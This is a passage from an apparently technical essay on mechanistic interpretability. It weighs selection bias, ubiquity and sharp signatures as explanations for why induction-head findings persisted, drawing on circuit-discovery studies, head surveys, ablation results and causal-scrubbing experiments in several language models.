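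The choice of test cases is another source of selection. Conmy and colleagues needed correct answers to compare their results with, so for five of their six tasks (all but induction) they chose behaviours for which earlier work had already produced a complete circuit. This is a sensible way to check a method, but it leaves out every behaviour that people had tried and failed to explain. Even on the known circuits, the results were uneven and depended heavily on which contrasting prompts supplied the replacement signals.

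*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls the bias that results from choosing tasks in this way "streetlight interpretability". The name comes from a joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. The review has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, so the criticism comes from people who do this work themselves. It is a judgement about the field, and the review does not estimate how far the choice of tasks has distorted the record.

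### One task, several mechanisms

A behaviour that is easy to define may still have a messy mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual workflow returns one circuit for each set of prompts, even if the model handles some of those prompts differently. They tested whether researchers would notice such differences.

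Their measure is faithfulness, which compares the model's performance with only the circuit intact to its normal performance. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component's signal replaced, then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than the disabled model scores 0. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for adding numbers and another for entity binding (remembering, for example, which object is in which box). Each contained the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task but only 0.12 on addition. The researchers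 then mixed the two sets of prompts and searched for a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. A researcher who saw only these last two scores would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

They next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or kind of words but not the task itself. For each pair of related variants, they tested whether the circuit from one also worked on the other, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the noise in the test.

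| Task | Variants | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the indirect object | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The table counts each pair of variants once per model, for up to three models. Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task.

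Induction did best, with all nine pairs transferring both ways. This fits the view that induction heads are an unusually clean finding. The result does not depend on the 2022 definition, because Rai and colleagues searched for the circuits without using induction scores. But the comparison was uneven, because the induction variants differed only in the length of the matching pattern, while entity binding had 17 variants and many more ways to fail. The nine results also come from just three variants, each tested in three models. A fairer test would vary repeated text as widely as the other tasks, for example by including translations or approximate repeats.

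As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They calculate which connections matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar profiles, and find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the sorting largely kept the two variants apart. In four pairs it gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random sorting produced such a separation in two of the seven. Elsewhere, the method was not consistently better than random sorting, and they treat the groups as hypotheses. Researchers also still have to choose the task and assemble the prompts, and a behaviour they didn't think to include cannot form a group.

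These results weaken one form of the selection argument. Researchers who start from a task choose well-defined behaviours, but those behaviours don't always have clean mechanisms. Tasks that are equally easy to state can differ in how many mechanisms a model uses for them, and researchers usually learn this only after they have started. Choosing well-defined tasks is therefore likely to produce some findings that last and some that later prove incomplete.

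### How later accounts tell the story

Later descriptions of the discovery are not always reliable. A 2022 article in Quanta Magazine correctly says that researchers studied two-layer models first and took up the question of larger models in the second paper, but it is less careful about what that paper found. It says that induction heads appear to contribute strongly to some remarkable behaviours of the most complex models, including arithmetic. The large-model heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in detail copied text, translated, and matched simple templates. They mentioned arithmetic as an ability that can appear suddenly, but did not trace it to induction heads.

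Specialists can get the order wrong too. Elhage and colleagues started from the weights of a small model and arrived at the task afterwards. Rai and colleagues, however, list the 2021 paper among studies that define a task, build a set of prompts and then look for one circuit, and they count induction heads among the circuits found by overwriting signals. A reader who relied on that description would conclude that Elhage and colleagues had picked induction in advance as a well-defined behaviour, and would take the discovery as an example of the streetlight problem.

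## Whole-model surveys and the frequency of clean mechanisms

A published example of a clean attention head shows that one head has a clear role, but not how many other heads in the same model have one. If nearly every head were clean, cleanness could hardly explain why induction heads in particular lasted as a finding. If clean heads are rare, researchers probably selected the examples they published. To find out how common clean heads are, researchers have to examine every component of a model and count the unreadable ones too.

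### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each layer, they first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A feature often responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being inside a question.

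Each autoencoder worked on the combined output of a layer's 12 heads, so the researchers needed a way to assign features to heads. A feature is a long vector with one stretch for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the stretch of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For every head, they took the ten features with the highest share. One team member then looked at the passages that activated each feature, the earlier tokens it drew on and the next tokens it made more likely. They counted a head as a candidate for having a single role if all ten features were closely related. Only 14 heads passed, just under 10 per cent.

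The paper's abstract gives the share of polysemantic heads as "at least 90%", while the body gives it as about 90%. The second wording is safer because the method can err in both directions. It can undercount polysemantic heads, since a head with ten related features may have an unrelated eleventh. It can also overcount them, since ten features that seem unrelated may share one abstract role that the reader missed.

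Kissane and colleagues checked one of the polysemantic heads without using autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web links. The researchers wrote artificial prompts for each task and removed the heads of that layer one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

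The survey also separated two induction heads that had seemed redundant. Head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while 5.1 mostly responds only when two or more do. On random tokens, the induction score of 5.1 rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once the matching stretch was at least two tokens long, while 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. The researchers then changed a token in real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. The score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. The usual test repeats a long random sequence in full, so nearly all the matches are long and the two heads look alike.

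### Sixteen heads followed through training

The number of heads with a clear role also depends on the rule for assigning roles. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) classified every head in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the kind of model in which Elhage and colleagues discovered induction. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions suffered most. A program compared these tokens with a list of patterns, including repeated sequences, matching brackets and common phrases, and the head took the label of the pattern that accounted for the most tokens. The researchers also looked at attention patterns and read examples themselves.

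| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| Matching brackets and similar pairs | 1 | 2 |
| Other common phrases | 4 | 4 |

Every head received a label, but the labelling rule made that likely. In the researchers' example, a head could count as a bracket head if brackets explained 30 per cent of its tokens, even if another 40 per cent had no explanation. The program matched 98 per cent of the tokens for one bracket head, but only 23 per cent for another. One of the phrase heads handles stock phrases from news reports, verbs with a separated partner ("prevent ... from") and the words that follow a quotation. Kissane and colleagues would probably have called it polysemantic. Wang and colleagues also did not fully understand the current-token head, despite its simple name.

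Some heads also changed roles during training. After 8,500 of the 50,000 training steps, the first-layer head that later helped to match brackets was completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". The two heads that became previous-token heads also seem to have started out predicting common phrases. A survey at that point would have classified all three heads differently.

The most useful part of this study for judging cleanness is a measure that involves no reading of text. The researchers varied one head's weights at random, favouring variations that kept the loss low, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. If $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $w$ for the varied ones and $\ell_n$ for the average loss on $n$ samples, the estimate is

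$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right),$$

where the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. A high value means that the head's weights hold a lot of information, as they would if it had memorised many phrases. In the second layer, the heads that follow simple rules, such as induction and bracket matching, tended to have lower values. When the researchers grouped the heads by how this value changed over training, the groups matched the types they had assigned by behaviour.

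Wang and colleagues have some confidence in the ranking but cannot guarantee that the values are accurate. Even so, the result suggests that induction heads are simple in a way that does not depend on whether people find them easy to read. Hindsight about which findings lasted could not easily have produced this result.

### The cost of explaining one head

Explaining a head takes far more work than labelling it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to explain a single head of GPT-2 Small, 10.7, across the full range of the model's training text. Earlier researchers had seen such heads only on narrow tasks, where the heads seemed to work against the right answer. They lowered the logit of the correct name in sentences about who gave something to whom, and of the correct continuation in repeated random tokens, where they looked like induction heads in reverse.

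McDougall and colleagues found that one role explains both observations. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which raises the probability of "war".

The evidence came partly from the weights. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96 per cent, a prediction of the token makes the head attend more strongly to that token than to any other. The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is the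 average divergence with only copy suppression left and $\bar{D}_{\text{mean}}$ the divergence when the head's direct effect is replaced by its average, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean}}} = 0.769.$$

It took five researchers to explain 76.9 per cent of one head out of 144. That head was convenient to study because most of its effect on the loss went directly to the output rather than through later components. They still could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly. They saw signs of copy suppression in other models but had not worked out the mechanism there.

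They also wrote that induction heads had been explained in as much detail only in toy models. Scherlis's partial account of an induction head, for example, came from a two-layer model. So in 2023, induction heads were well regarded more because researchers could repeatedly find the behaviour than because they had explained any one head in a real language model more fully.

### Four heads in a commercial model

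Researchers at Anthropic have since looked at heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting heads and applies it to four cases, not a survey of the model. The tool opens with a plot of the heads by whatever metrics the user selects, and the researchers recommend looking at the extremes because those heads are "often the ones doing something interpretable". This is a good way to find a head to study, but anyone who judged by those heads would overestimate how common interpretable heads are.

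Induction "ran cleanly end to end", even though the example went beyond literal repetition. At the word "gleam" in a poem, the head attended to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme, and it made another line break more likely. The induction score used to find such heads counts only exact matches, so it does not measure this looser kind of induction.

Another head, already known for calculating the width of a line of text, turned out to have two unrelated behaviours as well, connecting the pieces of long words and connecting the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The researchers picked this head partly because a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation in data separated the three behaviours so well. But when they tried every year in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, which none of their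 earlier analysis had revealed.

The researchers never formed a hypothesis about the third head precise enough to test against a large set of examples. Earlier work had identified it as a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to find content marked as relevant and copy it when it is about to appear in the model's output. The researchers' best guess is that both behaviors reflect a single role.

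The researchers only partly understood the fourth head, which attends from a place to something that does not belong with it. They generated 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's cities, and in 98 per cent of them the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much less clear on real text, where some passages contained no mismatched item and others were not about places.

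One clean case in four is no basis for estimating how often heads are clean, because the researchers chose all four and used induction to introduce the tool. The comparison is still informative because the team, model and tool were the same throughout, so differences in skill or equipment cannot explain why induction went smoothly and the third head did not. However, the researchers had years of earlier work on induction to guide them.

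### A success rate for prompts

Researchers can also state how often a method works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the same commercial model with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another on the way to an output. To draw them, they replaced the neurons in the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features that are easier to read, then traced the model's response to one prompt at a time. They reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but warned that the rate is hard to quantify.

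The researchers also called their published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". In one example, the model prepares the rhyming word of a poem's line before it starts the line. The researchers add in a note that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They did not know whether the model had not planned in the other poems or their method had missed the planning.

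The one-quarter figure and the 10 per cent figure for single-role heads measure different things. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an induction head attends where it does.

The method attracted further work even though it failed on most of the prompts its makers tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, though reusing a method is not the same as building on a particular mechanism.

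### The advantage of familiar roles

Such counts may favour mechanisms that people already know. Luger and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder tends to split a general behaviour such as induction across many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token, such as "board" after an earlier "blackboard". A reader who sees ten of these will group them as one role because induction is familiar. If a head has an equally general role that nobody has described, ten of its features may look unrelated, and the head will then count as polysemantic.

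The answer-selection head may be such a case, since multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue activate separate sets of its features. Researchers likewise gave copy suppression different labels on different tasks until somebody saw what the behaviors had in common. So some of the 130 heads that seemed polysemantic in GPT-2 Small could be clean heads with unfamiliar roles.

The tools also have limitations. About a fifth of the features that Kissane and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Small had no clear interpretation, and the autoencoders only approximate the heads' output. In surveys that remove heads, a head may look unimportant because later heads compensate for its loss. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads for the task with names, head 10.7 and one similar head accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation.

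With these reservations, the GPT-2 Small survey supports part of the sceptic's case. Heads with one readable role seem to be a small minority, so a literature mostly about such heads would not be typical of what models contain. But a survey of heads does not show what later became of each finding.

The 14 candidates would be a reasonable place to start looking for that information, because they came from applying a rule to the whole model. Some may belong to already well-known types, but the survey also found new ones, such as heads that copy prepositions. Researchers could count the later studies that added something about each of the unfamiliar heads among the 14, and do the same for a similar number of the other 130. If the single-role heads attracted no more work than the rest, having one readable role would be a poor explanation for why research on induction heads continued.

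## Cross-model comparisons and the ubiquity explanation

Ubiquity can explain why research on induction heads continued while other findings stalled only if induction heads are more common than other mechanisms, not just searched for in more models. Suppose one mechanism exists in 90% of models, but researchers have searched for it in only two. They will find it in two at most. If another mechanism exists in 60% of models and they have searched 40, they will find it in about 24, and the rarer mechanism will look more common.

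### Where researchers have found induction heads

Of the 34 models that Olsson and colleagues studied, twelve were small, with one to six layers, and six were full-scale, with 4 to 40 layers. The others were small models trained only on books and a few one- and two-layer models with a changed design. In the changed design, each head replaces the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it,

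$$\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $\alpha$ and the function $\sigma$ keeps the share between 0 and 1. A head in this design can match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do.

This suggests why induction heads are so common. Any standard transformer with two attention layers can form them, and they help it predict text. In his comment on the paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens. He thought this depended more on how useful induction was for the data than on the model.

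The 34 models also share a design that adds no positional information to the residual stream, so they could not use GPT-2's alternative circuit, which passes positions from one head to another. Some of the uniformity across the models may therefore come from this design.

Later searches covered models from other organisations. For *Induction Mosaic*, Neel Nanda, who had worked on both Anthropic papers, used his own software library to calculate the induction score of every head in about 40 open models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports scores for every head of OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters. Heads that mattered for few-shot tasks generally scored higher on prefix matching than heads that mattered when the prompt had no examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that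 about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, another Meta model, scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

The 2022 definition of induction heads required both prefix matching and copying, but the Llama study used only prefix matching, on the grounds that less relevant heads often copy well too. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses only prefix matching, citing a pruning experiment by Bansal and colleagues. When they removed heads starting with the weakest copiers, total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removal, so nearly all heads seem to copy a little.

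That is a fair reason not to use copying to pick out induction heads. But a head that attends to the right token without promoting it meets only half of the original definition. Dropping the copying requirement made the test easier to run on new models, but it also made the term "induction head" less informative about what a head does.

### High scores and uneven effects

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports a test of eight small open models, run as part of a study of how models represent the tokens they take in and produce. The best head in each model had an induction score between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. By this score alone, all eight models have excellent induction heads, but the test also shows that the score can leave out a lot.

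He then set the output of the top head to zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing copied sequences. For comparison, he did the same with 24 random heads from each model, and separately with the whole MLP block in the top head's layer. In the table, a positive number means the model lost some of its in-context learning. The last column gives the distance between the top head's effect and the average random head's, in standard deviations.

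| Model | Top induction score | Loss without top head | Loss without MLP block | Distance from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
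| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The effect was statistically significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which are also the only models in which removing the head did more damage than removing the MLP block. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or absent. GPT-2 Small and OPT-125M have almost identical top scores, yet removing the head had no harmful effect in GPT-2 Small and a clear one in OPT-125M. Across the eight models, those with higher scores tended to show more in-context learning (a rank correlation of 0.57), but with so few models this could easily be due to chance.

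Induction may still be important in GPT-2 despite these results, because the model has several induction heads and the others may compensate when one is missing. The significance test was also crude. With 24 random heads, its lowest possible p-value was 0.04, which all three significant results had, and Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for the number of tests. The experiment does show that researchers can find a high-scoring head in every model without learning whether any of those models depends on it. It is therefore not well established that these heads are important in every model, even though their attention pattern is known to be ubiquitous.

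### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott compared previous-token heads across models more systematically. He used Pythia, a suite of open models from the research group EleutherAI with public snapshots from throughout training, and studied nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models with different seeds have the same design and training data but different starting weights. Olsson and colleagues had trained each of their models only once, so they could not tell whether a result came from the design or from chance in that run.

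Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

its average attention to the token just before. He followed the highest score in each model. It began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. The average correlation between the curves of two models was 0.99 if they had the same size and 0.95 if they did not. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

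The heads were much less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but not much agreement. Knowing where a previous-token head is in one model therefore helps only a little in finding it in another, even if the two models differ only in their random seed.

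Most of the snapshots came from the first 1,000 steps, so the study provides more evidence about the onset of these heads than about their later development. It also covers only attention, and Trott notes that he did not investigate what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. Saldaña Ulloa's experiment exposed the same gap for induction heads.

He chose previous-token heads because they were simple, well established and likely to appear even in small models. One objection he considers is that this makes for a limited case study. He replies that if findings carry over between models at all, they should do so here, and that the case perhaps reflects a "lower bound" of tractability. This is a good reason to start with an easy case, since a failure would have cast serious doubt on the idea of general findings. But a success in the easiest case is closer to an upper limit on what to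 expect from the others. It can't be used to estimate how often a mechanism would recur if it hadn't been picked for its simplicity.

### Other circuits in the same models

Induction heads could still be special if other mechanisms were less widespread in the same models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give the best evidence on this. They followed four types of head through training in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

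- induction heads;
- successor heads, which raise the next item in an ordered series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday";
- copy suppression heads, which lower a predicted token that has already appeared;
- name-mover heads, which copy the right name at the end of a sentence about who gave something to whom.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found. Successor heads emerged in a similar period, and name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths. So in this model family, induction heads were not clearly more widespread than the other three types.

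The individual heads were less stable than the types. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover head took up its role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Its main successor faded late in training, just as another head strengthened. To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers measured how much each step in the indirect-object circuit depended on the type of head that should supply it. Those shares were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable across snapshots. However, the larger models used duplicate-token heads in the circuit while Pythia-160M did not, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

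Tigges and colleagues point out that all the Pythia models learned from the same data. If models learn common patterns before rare ones, shared data would make the same heads appear at about the same time in models of any size. The study's results also come from one model family, on simple tasks that earlier researchers had studied, and cover only types of head for which tests already existed. These heads are all fairly clean mechanisms, so the comparison shows that induction heads are ordinary among well-known heads, but not whether they are ordinary among heads in general.

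A mechanism can also be widespread in the sense that a model uses it for many different inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this with six tasks and five models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of attention heads and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. These circuits were very consistent across examples, covering a median of 89 per cent of an example's components with one estimation method and 78 per cent with another.

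They then asked whether the circuit was specific to its task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when researchers remove the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points by the first method and 5.4 by the second. Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific, with gaps of 29 and 27 points, but the recurring neurons covered only about 4 per cent of those in a typical example.

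In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. Components like these may recur because almost every task depends on them, so recurrence is weaker evidence that a component explains how the model does a particular task. None of the six tasks was plain induction, so this result does not settle how specific induction heads are.

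### When two heads count as the same

Whether a mechanism is ubiquitous depends on how alike two instances have to be. Trott lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, where they are, when they form, how they interact with other components, and what geometric structure they occupy. He says induction heads correspond in the first four ways, but the evidence on position is weak. In the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed in the last layer. In their five- and six-layer models with MLP blocks, induction heads formed more in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half.

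Even induction heads in the same layer can behave differently. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five in layer 15 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, so that later tokens had several earlier copies. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. A fourth spread its attention to the tokens around each earlier copy.

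When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times. Most of the heads attended more to successors from the matching version. One head attended evenly at first and favored the matching version only after the third repetition, which they took as a sign of learning, perhaps from an error signal. A simpler possibility is that the head matches on more than one preceding token, as one of the induction heads in GPT-2 Small does. They looked only at attention in a single model, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

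All these heads fit the usual description of an induction head. If the definition requires only attention to what followed an earlier copy, they are five instances of one mechanism. If it also specifies which copy the head attends to, they are several mechanisms, and nobody knows how widespread each one is. The usual test is also not designed to find some related heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the word's meaning. The researchers located them with a separate score based on copying whole words, and the paper's project page reports such heads in four open models.

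A broad definition makes almost any mechanism look common. "Heads that track names" would probably be found in more models than "name-mover heads". Comparing induction heads with stalled findings is therefore unfair if people define induction heads broadly but require the stalled findings to match the exact circuit in the original paper.

### Widespread mechanisms and fruitful ones

A narrow finding that led to a lot of work would count against the ubiquity explanation, as would a widespread one that led to little.

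The indirect-object circuit is a narrow finding that later research built on. Researchers first worked it out in one model, GPT-2 Small, for one kind of sentence. Conmy and colleagues later used it to check an automated method, and McDougall and colleagues explained a head that had seemed to work against it. According to Li and Subramani, another team found that GPT-2 Medium reuses 78 per cent of the circuit's attention heads for a task about the colours of objects. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help with the indirect-object task in Pythia, although they had hurt performance in the original circuit. Much of this work began before anyone knew how far the circuit extended, so researchers did not need evidence of ubiquity to build on it. The finding was also clean, since the task has a clear right answer, and that may have helped.

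Convincing examples of common mechanisms that attracted little sustained work are harder to find. Previous-token heads are probably at least as common as induction heads, because the standard induction circuit needs one, and they are just as easy to detect. Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their presence in many language models was widely accepted. Yet much of the interest in them comes from their role in induction, and Trott's study of their development appeared only in 2025. Name-mover heads also recurred across the Pythia models, but by 2024 nobody had described what they do on ordinary text. These examples suggest that ubiquity is not enough to attract sustained work, but testing this would require counting later studies of each mechanism.

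Follow-up research can also be the reason a finding is known to be ubiquitous. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models, and it took further research to show that they were widespread. Each replication in a new model counted both as evidence of ubiquity and as follow-up. A finding that nobody follows up is known only in the model where it was first seen, however common it is. Known ubiquity and later work would therefore be correlated across findings even if ubiquity had no influence on what researchers chose to study.

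This effect is stronger because induction heads are easier to test for. A researcher can look for them with only a string of repeated random tokens, without writing examples or needing a model that is good at any task. Looking for the indirect-object circuit requires suitable sentences, altered versions of them, a model that can do the task, and a way to estimate each component's effect. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the compute required, whereas Nanda could run the induction test on about 40 models.

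The more demanding searches are also less reliable. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.23 for circuits that two methods found for the same task, and 0.56 for circuits that one method found for two different tasks. If two teams used different methods to look for the same circuit in two models, they could easily conclude that the models work differently. Researchers who look for induction heads mostly use the same score, so their results agree more readily.

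Induction heads appear in models from several organisations, but when Tigges and colleagues looked for three other types of head in the same models, they found those too. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that ubiquity sets induction heads apart from other well-known mechanisms. They probably seem so exceptional largely because they are easy to test for. To find out how unusual they are among heads in general, researchers could draw heads at random from one model, write an equally simple test for each, and run all the tests on the same collection of other models.

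## Experiments on the sharp-signature explanation

The sharp signature of induction heads includes their attention pattern on random tokens and their sudden formation during training. Many readers also include a causal link to in-context learning, because that ability improves at the same time. Researchers have tested each of the three, with different results.

### The attention pattern

The random-token test shows where a head attends, but not what makes it attend there. Researchers at Redwood Research used a method called causal scrubbing to check the usual explanation in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. A hypothesis about a head implies that only some paths through the model matter, so the researchers ran the others on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, this should hardly worsen the model's predictions.

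They measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to be especially useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when its two induction heads received unrelated text. If $L$ is the loss under a particular hypothesis, the share of the heads' contribution that the hypothesis recovers is

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

In the simple account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its keys depend only on the previous-token head, and the information it moves depends only on the token it attends to. The researchers tested these three claims separately and together, then relaxed them step by step.

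| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Information moved | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' usual effect, whatever the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

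The textbook account recovered about a third of what these heads do, even in the kind of small model where researchers first described them. Scherlis's figure of 65 per cent came from idealising where an induction head attends, without accounting for what makes it attend there. The Redwood researchers were not surprised by their result, and some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper had guessed roughly the right numbers. The simple account was still useful because its failures revealed specific things it left out, such as matches on more than one token.

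The link between induction heads and copying holds up well in larger models, as long as researchers remove enough heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines serial recall, in which a model has to reproduce a list in order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally followed one item with the next item on the list with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 of its induction heads lowered that probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing a single induction head had almost no effect, and the gap between induction heads and random heads became clear only when about ten were removed. Two other model families never learned the task reliably, so the result may not apply to them. In Llama, at least, many heads contribute to copying, which may also be why removing only the top head had such uneven effects in Saldaña Ulloa's eight small models.

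### The sudden change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models without MLP blocks on an artificial task to find out why induction heads form so abruptly. Each input had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model could answer only by looking up the label in its input. It first learned to guess between the two labels and stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for some time. Then its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

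The researchers suspected that several parts of the mechanism, each useless without the others, were improving together. They illustrated this with three sets of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose products have to match those of the target values $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2.$$

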